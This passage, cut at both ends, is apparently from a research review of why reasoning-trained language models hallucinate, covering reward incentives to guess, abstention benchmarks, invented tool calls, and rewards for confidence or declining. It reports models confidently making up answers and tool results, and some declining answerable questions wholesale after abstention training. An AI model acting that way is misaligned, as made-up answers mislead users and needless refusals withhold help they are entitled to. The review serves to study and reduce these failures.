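| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3% | 77.1 → 30.0% | 19.1 → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4% | 48.6 → 33.1% | 47.4 → 63.5% |

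("Off" means minimal effort for the two GPT-5 models, and "on" means the lowest effort or budget tested, or Qwen's normal thinking.)

A few hundred tokens of thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its wrong answers, even though it attempted more questions. Raising effort further increased the rate of wrong answers by 9 points but added few right answers. In the first few hundred tokens, the model probably recalls most of the facts that thinking can help it recall, so the remaining questions are mostly ones it can only guess at or decline.

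With thinking on, three of the six models attempted more questions and three attempted fewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest to fitting the explanation that reasoning models hallucinate more because they make more claims. It attempted 29 more questions per 100, which added a net 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones, while the share of its attempts that were wrong barely changed (70 percent without thinking and 68 percent with it).

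### Results that don't fit

gpt-oss-20b, which had the largest increase in the Singapore study, did the opposite in *PhantomBench*. That benchmark asks about things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", so any answer that treats them as real counts as a hallucination. Reasoning models generally did worse than ordinary ones, but gpt-oss-20b had a lower hallucination rate at medium effort than at low effort on all eight combinations of subject and question type. When asked where an invented term came from, for instance, its rate fell from 73 to 44 percent.

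Much of this improvement may not be real. At medium effort, the model often kept thinking until it hit the token limit, and the benchmark excluded those runs. Only 25 percent of the runs on that question finished, so the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 11 to 86 percent. At high effort, so few runs finished that the researchers reported no results. The improvement is secure only for questions about the meaning of invented terms, where the rate fell from 55 percent at low effort to 41 percent. Even if every unfinished run had ended in a hallucination, the rate would have been 53 percent.

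The researchers suggest that extra thinking may have helped the model retrieve knowledge, but there is nothing to retrieve about a term that doesn't exist. Another possibility, which nobody has tested, is that longer thinking gives the model more chances to find that it has no associations with the term, whereas it can think of plausible years for a real professor's award even if it doesn't know the date.

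Effort also made little difference to GPT-5.5 in one part of *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that describes a small world to the model and then asks questions about it. In simple grid-based worlds, GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8 percent without thinking and between 4.8 and 5.0 percent at every effort level tested. On chess positions, though, thinking reduced its error rate from 48.3 to 0.3 percent. Neither result conflicts with the Singapore study, because in *HalluWorld* the model can work out most answers from the description and seldom needs to recall obscure facts.

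The benchmark's most relevant questions are about records of a computer session that may not contain the answer, so the correct response can be "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 got 80.8 percent of these right without thinking, 77.9 at low effort, 76.9 at medium, 84.3 at high and 78.6 at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with abstaining. But there were only about 105 such questions, so the drop from no thinking to medium effort is about four answers and could easily be chance.

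*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on requests to fix bugs that didn't exist, and also found no clear effect from more reasoning effort. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5 percent of the time at low effort and 65.8 percent at the highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect.

### Effort and training

How many questions a model answers depends on more than its knowledge. With the same stored knowledge, gpt-oss-20b gave 25 more wrong answers per 100 questions when it thought for longer. A gap as large as the 17 points between o3 and o1 on PersonQA could therefore arise without any loss of knowledge. This doesn't show that the gap did arise that way, and OpenAI hasn't published how long either model thought about those questions.

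These experiments can't show what reasoning training does, because every effort level uses the same trained model, and switching thinking off doesn't undo the training. If outcome-based training had made gpt-oss-20b less likely to answer "I don't know", that effect could be equally strong at low and high effort, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal it.

How a model responds to the effort setting may partly depend on its training. As Gekhman and colleagues note, developers train models with a thinking switch to recognise the instruction that controls it. A model could also learn that "high effort" means persisting until it has an answer. The Singapore results are weak evidence of this, because the increases of 9 points or more in the table are all in models with a built-in control. Forcing models to continue with "Wait" had mixed effects and sharply reduced wrong answers in one case. But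 the models tested with "Wait" were also small and knew few of the answers, which could explain the difference just as well. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to test the same model before and after it, with the same questions and prompt.

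## Does reasoning training make models less willing to say they do not know?

The effort setting changes how often a trained model answers, but training has already influenced when it declines. The reward used in training may make models less willing to say they do not know. In outcome-based training, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" usually both earn no reward, so guessing can increase the model's reward but not reduce it.

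### Why guessing pays

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang made the best-known version of this argument in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, though about tests rather than training rewards. When abstaining earns nothing, even a very unsure guess is worth making. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains, and a developer who picks models by their scores will pick the one that guesses.

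The paper also explains where false answers come from. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from everyone else's. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but right-or-wrong grading gives developers little reason to train it that way.

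The same incentive to guess applies to ordinary chatbots chosen for their accuracy, so it can't by itself explain why o3 would guess more than o1. Tests also affect behaviour only indirectly, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Outcome-based training has a more direct effect because it applies the same scoring rule to the model's answers throughout training. Vempala made this connection in a talk, blaming the training that follows text prediction for penalising "I don't know" as much as an error.

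DeepSeek's algorithm is one example of how this could work. It scores each answer against the average of a group of 16. Suppose the model declines a hard question 8 times and guesses 8 times, getting one guess right. The table shows how strongly training then encourages (positive numbers) or discourages (negative numbers) each response.

| Response | Only right answers earn a point | Wrong answers also lose a point |
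|---|---|---|
| The right guess | +3.87 | +2.29 |
| Each of 7 wrong guesses | −0.26 | −1.04 |
| Each of 8 "I don't know" replies | −0.26 | +0.63 |
| Average over the 8 guesses | +0.26 | −0.63 |

Training with the usual reward pushes the model towards guessing, even though seven in eight guesses are wrong. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer pushes it away from guessing.

If all eight guesses had been wrong, however, all 16 responses would have earned zero and the algorithm would have changed nothing. The pressure to guess therefore comes from questions the model sometimes gets right, and many mathematics problems are of this kind. Only experiments can show whether a habit of guessing learned on those problems carries over to questions about obscure facts.

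Researchers at the lab Transluce suggested the same cause for o3 in April 2025, after testing a pre-release version. They argued that if training rewards only correct answers, the model has no incentive to admit it can't solve a problem, and may give its best guess in case it is right. They also noted that o3 could no longer see its earlier chains of thought when a user asked how it had reached an answer, so it might have to make up an explanation. Transluce could not inspect o3's training to test either hypothesis.

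### The journal version

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the OpenAI paper, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It keeps the original argument, gives the correct penalty of 3 for a 75 percent threshold, and adds an experiment with four reasoning models. The models took the whole SimpleQA test, first without instructions about scoring and then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below come from subtracting the published scores.

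| Percent of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 46 |

Three of the models answered nearly every question, but Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of them, so reasoning training evidently doesn't make all models equally willing to answer. Willingness can also vary within a single model. GPT-5 declined 44 percent of a sample of these questions in the effort experiments, where the prompt included an invitation to decline.

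The last column also suggests that Claude had mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly. If it answered every question when told to guess, it gained 9 right answers and 24 wrong ones per 100 questions. About 73 percent of the extra answers were therefore wrong, compared with 45 percent of those it gave by default.

Kalai and colleagues then tried to reduce errors by having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 percent. All four models lost some accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. This supports the claim that common tests favour guessing, but it isn't evidence that any developer rejected a method for this reason, or that training made these models guess.

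### Refusals before and after training

To measure how reasoning training affects a model's willingness to say it does not know, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) did this with four small open models, which they trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer scored one point and a wrong answer scored zero. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but on a solvable problem that reply also scored zero.

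The four models were then tested on questions without an answer. Some were mathematics problems with a missing or contradictory condition. In one, the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15, and the question is "What is the previous angle?" Others were factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. After training, refusal rates fell for all four models, in some cases by more than 80 percent.

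As a control, the researchers trained the same models again after replacing 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable ones. On those problems, the models earned the point only by refusing to answer.

| Share of unanswerable questions declined | Mathematics, usual training | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual, usual training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
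| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

This is the clearest evidence that rewarding right answers can make models stop saying "I don't know". Both runs used the same algorithm, so the cause was whether refusals were ever rewarded, not reinforcement learning itself. The effect also spread from mathematics to factual questions, although the smallest model learned little from the new problems.

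The experiment measures only how often the models attempt an answer. Every specific answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so the error rate per attempt is 100 percent before and after training. The answerable tests were all mathematics, so they can't show whether the models' factual answers became less reliable, or whether the retrained models would also refuse factual questions they could answer. A model that declined every factual question would score 100 percent in the last column.

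OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by altering solvable ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87 percent of the problems to be valid. The invalid problems matter little for the main result, because the mathematics tests in the table used problems that people had labelled.

### A wider test of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a careful model should not answer outright. Some had false premises, some asked about events after the model's training, and some left out necessary details, such as a dog's weight when asking how much of a drug to give it. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. A small language model judged the replies and was 88 percent accurate on a sample labelled by people.

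Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. One was a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and the other was s1.1, which started as a Qwen model. Their developers had fine-tuned both to imitate chains of thought from stronger models. Neither went through outcome-based training itself, so a reward for right answers could have influenced them only indirectly, through the stronger models and the examples the developers selected. The comparison has nevertheless become the standard citation for the view that reasoning training harms abstention.

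The more relevant result comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training the model to imitate good answers and then tuning it on preferences made it abstain more often when it should, except on questions that lacked necessary context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, then made it abstain less often. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correctness has too much influence on how the model handles uncertain questions. This fits Song, Shi and Zhao's experiment well, though the Tülu result comes from a single training recipe.

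Kirichenko and colleagues also scored answers to solvable problems. s1.1 got more of the mathematics and science problems right than the Qwen model did, even though it abstained less on the unsolvable ones. This doesn't settle whether abstaining less comes with less reliable answers on PersonQA or SimpleQA, where a model must recall a fact rather than work out an answer.

The models expressed uncertainty more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. A model might note that a quantity was missing, invent a value for it and then give a definite result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain accordingly. If so, models can still recognise unsolvable problems after training but fail to decline them.

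### Calls to tools that do not exist

Many models can call tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, and a model without the right tool should say so. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. The model had no tools in one test and an irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted it as a hallucination if the model invented a tool, used the wrong one or made up a result.

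Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks. The only difference in training was whether the model had to write out its thinking before it acted.

| | Hallucinates with no tool | Hallucinates with irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
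| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with the thinking step more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model trained with thinking also scored far higher on the task. If getting better at using tools makes a model more likely to call one, the thinking step might matter only because it speeds up learning. Comparing the two models at equal scores would distinguish between these explanations.

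In another run, the researchers trained the model only on school mathematics, without tools, and its tool hallucinations still increased steadily. Overfitting to tool use does not easily explain this. Like the results on unanswerable facts, the increase suggests that a habit of producing answers can spread beyond the subject of training.

Their comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off is weaker evidence. All four rates of acting when the model should decline were higher with thinking on, but with only about 300 requests, just one increase is clearly too large to be chance (from 36.2 to 56.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model with an irrelevant tool). As with the unanswerable problems, no request could succeed, so every attempt was an error and the study can't detect a change in error per attempt.

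### Does training also make answers worse?

Being less willing to abstain can lead a model to give more wrong answers, but it can't reduce the number of right ones, so if a model gets fewer answerable questions right after training, something else has changed as well. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* presents two papers on training and hallucination as conflicting. One found that a complete training pipeline reduces hallucination, and the other found that reinforcement learning often increases it, even after an earlier round of fine-tuning.

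Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, argued for complete training pipelines, in which developers first fine-tune a model on examples of long reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning with checked answers. They compared released models trained this way with models that had been through only one of the two stages.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Stages | Accuracy on SimpleQA | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Calibration error |
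|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-Z1-32B | both | 8.4 → 9.0% | 68.1 → 70.8% | 0.146 → 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 5.3 → 5.9% | 54.5 → 34.4% | 0.114 → 0.156 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-distilled version | fine-tuning only | 5.1 → 5.2% | 64.3 → 58.6% | 0.112 → 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | fine-tuning only | 7.8 → 5.2% | 60.6 → 62.3% | 0.110 → 0.183 |

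All four models with complete training were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts on both tests. DeepSeek R1, for example, got 28.5 percent of SimpleQA right, compared with 23.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Most models with partial training lost accuracy on at least one test.

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but wrong answers and abstentions lower accuracy equally. o3 was more accurate than o1 and also gave more wrong answers, and the same could be true of R1 compared with V3. So their results don't show whether the models differ in how often they attempt an answer, how often those attempts are wrong, or both. They do show that some partially trained models gave fewer right answers, which greater willingness to guess can't explain.

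Some of those losses were failures to answer rather than false claims. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented line until it reached its output limit and never gave an answer. This kind of repetition appeared in 17.8 percent of its failures on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6 percent for GLM-Z1-32B. Such a failure would annoy users but hardly mislead them.

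The choice of baselines also favours complete training. Yao and colleagues compared three of the four completely trained models with chat models, but most of the partially trained ones with base models, which have only learned to predict text. For Qwen3-32B they switched thinking on and off, which isn't a comparison of training. They acknowledge that they did none of the training themselves.

#### Calibration

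The last column of the table is relevant to a different explanation, that training makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. If answers with 80 percent agreement are right only 60 percent of the time, the gap for that group is 0.20. The calibration error is the average gap over all groups. This error fell for GLM-Z1-32B and rose for the three partially trained models.

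These changes are fairly small, except for Qwen3-14B's. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model, whose calibration was supposedly damaged, had an error of 0.127, hardly worse than the 0.120 of the fully trained GLM-Z1-32B. The measure also doesn't show whether a model became overconfident or underconfident, and only overconfidence would lead it to guess more.

Yao and colleagues tried to confirm the damage by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. They report that the probe did much worse on partially trained models, and conclude that these models had lost information about their own uncertainty. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the models' accuracies on TriviaQA. For one model, both are 15.5 percent, and a probe that always predicted "wrong" would score far higher than that.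 The table almost certainly contains the wrong numbers, so the paper has no usable evidence that the information is lost.

#### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that reasoning models hallucinate more, and attributed this to rewards that depend only on the final answer. They used TruthfulQA and the Chinese HalluQA, which contain questions likely to elicit false answers, and a language model judges whether each reply is truthful. They also used HaluEval-QA, in which the model picks the correct answer from two candidates. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

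| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2% | 70.6 → 51.8% | 59.1 → 51.1% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4% | 62.6 → 70.2% | 53.1 → 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9% | 38.4 → 11.6% | 32.0 → 3.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-distilled Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8% | 36.7 → 14.6% | 12.2 → 4.6% |

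HaluEval-QA is the most informative of the three here because the model has to choose an answer, so R1's 19-point drop can't come from a greater willingness to answer. At face value, its error rate per attempt rose from 29 to 48 percent.

However, the low scores, including R1's, may partly reflect failure to follow the answer format. Random guessing would score 50 percent, but the distilled Qwen model scored 11.6 percent, which is lower than a lack of knowledge alone would explain. Li and Ng's prompt asked models to write the chosen answer between special tags, and some of the errors they examined were incomplete outputs or answers that did not match the reference.

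o1 also did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, which doesn't fit a general rule that reasoning training causes hallucination. Only the gain on HaluEval-QA, which has 10,000 questions, is clearly larger than chance. The distilled Qwen model, meanwhile, makes a poor before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek built it on a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, not on the general chat model with which Li and Ng, and Yin and colleagues too, compared it.

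To find out why R1 did worse than V3, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most contained a mistake in the reasoning. The next most common problem was correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer but abandoned it as it kept reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) builds on this diagnosis, attributing reasoning models' hallucinations largely to false steps in the chain of thought. This explanation is plausible, but Li and Ng's sample includes only cases where V3 was right and R1 was wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often reasoning helped R1 avoid an error that V3 made.

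Li and Ng also give three mathematical reasons why such rewards might cause trouble.

- When right answers are rare, the training signal is mostly zero with an occasional large jump. If p is the chance of a right answer, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p). That is actually small when p is small, contrary to how they state the theorem, but it is large relative to the average signal. At p = 1 percent, the typical fluctuation is about ten times the average.
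- To find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying varied responses, and many of those will be false.
- A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it receives no signal to change.

These points better explain why training may fail to correct an error than why it would create one. The last point applies equally to a model that always says "I don't know", which would also get no reward and so no training signal. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to expect confident errors in particular. Explaining those requires the incentive argument that guessing is occasionally rewarded while abstaining never is.

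### Which explanation fits o3?

The explanation with the best experimental support is that reasoning training makes models less willing to say they do not know. When Song, Shi and Zhao changed the reward for refusals, the models' behaviour changed too, and the Tülu result also supports this explanation. It also fits the PersonQA results, where o3 attempted far more questions than o1 and gave more correct answers overall.

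If training had damaged o3's calibration, o3 would make more errors than o1 even if both answered the same number of questions, because its confidence would be a poorer guide to which answers to withhold. Yao and colleagues found some signs of worse calibration in partially trained models, but better calibration in the one fully trained model they measured. Unlike o3 overall, several of the partially trained models also gave many fewer right answers, so they are probably a poor guide to o3. Still, nobody has published the calibration of o1 and o3 on the same questions, and moderately worse calibration could account for some of o3's additional wrong answers.

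The remaining possibility is that o3's later training did less to restore caution. In Tülu 3, preference tuning raised abstention in most situations, but the outcome-based stage came afterwards, and no later stage restored the abstention that was lost. A developer who ordered the stages differently, or gave refusals more weight at the end, might get a more cautious model from the same reasoning training. This possibility is compatible with lost abstention and explains why the loss would persist in one product and not in another. It could also explain why Claude Opus 4.5 declines so many more questions than Grok 4, but neither company has published enough about its training to check this, and neither has OpenAI for o3.

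The questions in these experiments differ from OpenAI's in one important way. A model can detect that a mathematics problem lacks a condition, or that a tool is missing, by examining the request. To decline a PersonQA question, it has to recognise that it lacks a fact that some people know. Training might affect these two abilities differently. Song, Shi and Zhao had suitable models for testing this, with copies from before and after training, but nobody can answer the factual questions they used.

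## Can a model give more right answers without more wrong ones?

OpenAI's SimpleQA results suggest that training can remove errors and keep the right answers, which would be impossible if making more claims always forced more errors. The rates of right and wrong answers below come from the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI published abstention rates only for the two mini models, so the other three are calculated by subtracting the rates of right and wrong answers from 100%.

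| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54% |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 74% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 51 fewer questions than o4-mini, and gave 49 fewer wrong answers but only 2 fewer right ones. Withholding 51 of o4-mini's answers at random would have removed about 12 right ones. By abstaining, gpt-5-thinking-mini may have lost more than 2 right answers, because it may know more than o4-mini. OpenAI hasn't published how the newer model scores when it has to answer every question.

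The results for the larger models come closer to showing that a model can give more right answers without more wrong ones. gpt-5-thinking gave 6 fewer wrong answers than o3 and one more right answer, though a difference of one point could be chance. Abstentions alone are not enough to judge a model. The smallest model declined more than half the questions, but the answers it did give were still wrong about as often as o4-mini's.

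OpenAI wrote that reducing hallucinations was one focus of GPT-5's training. OpenAI also rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not do impossible tasks, such as answering a question about a missing image. It did not publish the rewards, so the evidence on how to train such a model comes from much smaller open models.

### Separate rewards for wrong answers and abstentions

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards on the same models and questions. The two-way reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. Both were used with DeepSeek's algorithm, so the three-way reward encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group of answers, and discourages it when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

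They trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without retrieved documents.

| Percent of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62% |
| From memory, two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 63% |
| From memory, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40% |
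| With documents, before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 59% |
| With documents, two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 48% |
| With documents, three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 30% |

When the model had documents, training with the three-way reward led it to give 7 more right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than before training. When it answered from memory, it gave about one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong ones. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward led to 6 to 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

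Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more right answers. Answering from memory after three-way training, it declined 68.5 percent of the questions and got 18.6 percent right, compared with 22.7 percent before training and 28.6 percent with the two-way reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, it declined 91 percent, and its share of right answers fell from an already low 7.9 percent to 3.6 percent.

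### When does caution become too costly?

Wei, Yang and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r) / 2. The results are for Llama, given documents and tested on CRAG, the dataset it was trained on.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
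|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points, a trade most users would accept. The next increase reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points, so about 63 percent of the additional answers withheld would have been right.

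Withholding some right answers is not necessarily a mistake. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for excessive caution. Of the questions a model declines, the share it would have got right should be below the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, a model passes if 63 percent of its withheld answers would have been right. It is doing what it was rewarded for, and the lost answers matter only to a user who would have set a lower threshold.

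Other cases are plain failures, where the model declines questions it could answer. In R-Tuning, an older method that Wei, Yang and colleagues used for comparison, the model learns to reply "I don't know" to training questions it got wrong in all 256 tries. Llama had solved 83 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, but after R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91 percent of them. The model trained with the three-way reward still solved 85 percent.

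*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, a Granite model with 2 billion parameters abstained on every question, although it had got 49 percent right when abstaining carried a penalty. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters abstained on 41 percent under the same reward, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent. On open-ended questions, the rewards did not reduce hallucinations, because the models wrote "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

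One remedy is to make the reward depend on the question. The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), for models that search the web, first estimates how often the model gets each training question right. It gives a larger reward for declining questions the model usually fails, and reduces the reward when the model declines more often than those estimates justify. *KARL* (2026) proposes another method of this kind, arguing that models trained to abstain still refuse too much and lose accuracy.

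### Stating a confidence instead of declining

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to finish each answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward was

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10 percent confidence costs only 0.01.

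If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which earns p² on average. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the probability that it is right. This would not always hold if a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, stated with 50 percent confidence, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0.

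Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. The "Other tests" figures in the table are averages over six other question sets, including SimpleQA.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
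| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The two trained models are almost equally accurate on HotpotQA, so if both always answer, each gets about 37 or 38 percent of the questions wrong. The confidence reward therefore made almost no difference to the usual counts of right and wrong answers, and a SimpleQA-style grader would mark a wrong answer as incorrect however low its stated confidence. But the model trained with the confidence reward gives users a way to tell which answers to doubt. The confidence stated by the model trained with the ordinary reward was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

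The benefit was smaller on questions outside the training set, where the model was still overconfident. It sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in different runs, with confidences that added up to more than 100 percent.

### Letting the user choose the threshold

With a fixed reward, the developer chooses how cautious the model is. Wu and colleagues tried to let the user choose instead by putting a random threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. But the model did not adjust to the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when the prompt set no penalty for errors.

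*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, published in October 2026, traces the failure to how DeepSeek's algorithm scores groups of answers. The algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the penalty for an error in any group with only two kinds of outcome. In a group with 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones, a right answer scores +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. Few groups had all three kinds of outcome.

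The new method, RLEC, subtracts the average but doesn't divide, so in this example a 9-point penalty has five times as much effect as a 1-point penalty. Very large penalties would then dominate training, so RLEC gradually shrinks the rewards for high thresholds. It shrinks them equally for right and wrong answers, so this doesn't change when answering earns more reward on average than not answering.

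This is the strongest of the 2026 results, because a single model, Qwen3-4B, learned to follow the user's threshold. Across eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate from about 19 to 49 percent and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68 to 81 percent. Per 100 questions, that removed roughly 16 wrong answers (from 26 to 10) and 14 right ones (from 55 to 41). Accuracy at 0.9 was still below the 90 percent the user had asked for.

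The trade-off was better at low thresholds. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, raising a low threshold removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones.

RLEC did much worse on SimpleQA, the test most like the one that started the dispute over o3. Averaged over all the thresholds, the accuracy of its answers fell 38 points short of the target, compared with 39 points for a model trained only to be right. A score that penalises errors according to the threshold did improve, from −0.21 to −0.11, but mostly because the model answered fewer questions, not because it chose well which ones to answer. If it had answered every question, it would have got only about 5 percent right. Such a small model may have too little knowledge to answer reliably, whichever questions it chooses.

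RLEC also did not clearly beat the simpler approach of Damani and colleagues. When the researchers withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, the two methods had similar error rates for the same number of answers. RLEC's advantage was that it could be made more selective than the other method, giving fewer answers with a lower error rate.

### Checking the reasoning

Another approach is to prevent errors instead of withholding them. Li and Ng, who blamed rewards that depend only on the final answer, tested one that also depends on the chain of thought. An automatic checker compares each sentence of the chain with a reference text and scores it +1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is added to a reward of 1 for a right answer. For example, a chain of ten sentences that leads to the right answer, with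 six supported, two contradicted and two neutral, earns 1 + (6 − 2)/10 = 1.4.

The method also works on individual sentences. It discourages contradicted sentences even in an answer that training would otherwise encourage, and it encourages supported sentences even in an answer that training would otherwise discourage.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48 to 83 percent, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 65 to 90 percent. HaluEval-QA makes the model pick one of two answers, so its error rate per attempt fell from 52 to 17 percent. Some of this improvement may come from learning the test's format, because the initial 48 percent is no better than guessing. But training on the same data with a reward for final answers alone did less well, and learning the format can't easily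 explain that difference.

Responses were about as long as with ordinary training, so the gain did not come from writing less. Li and Ng did not report how many claims the answers contained, or how often the model declined to answer on the other tests. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) also reward individual steps and report fewer hallucinations with equal or better accuracy.

### Long answers

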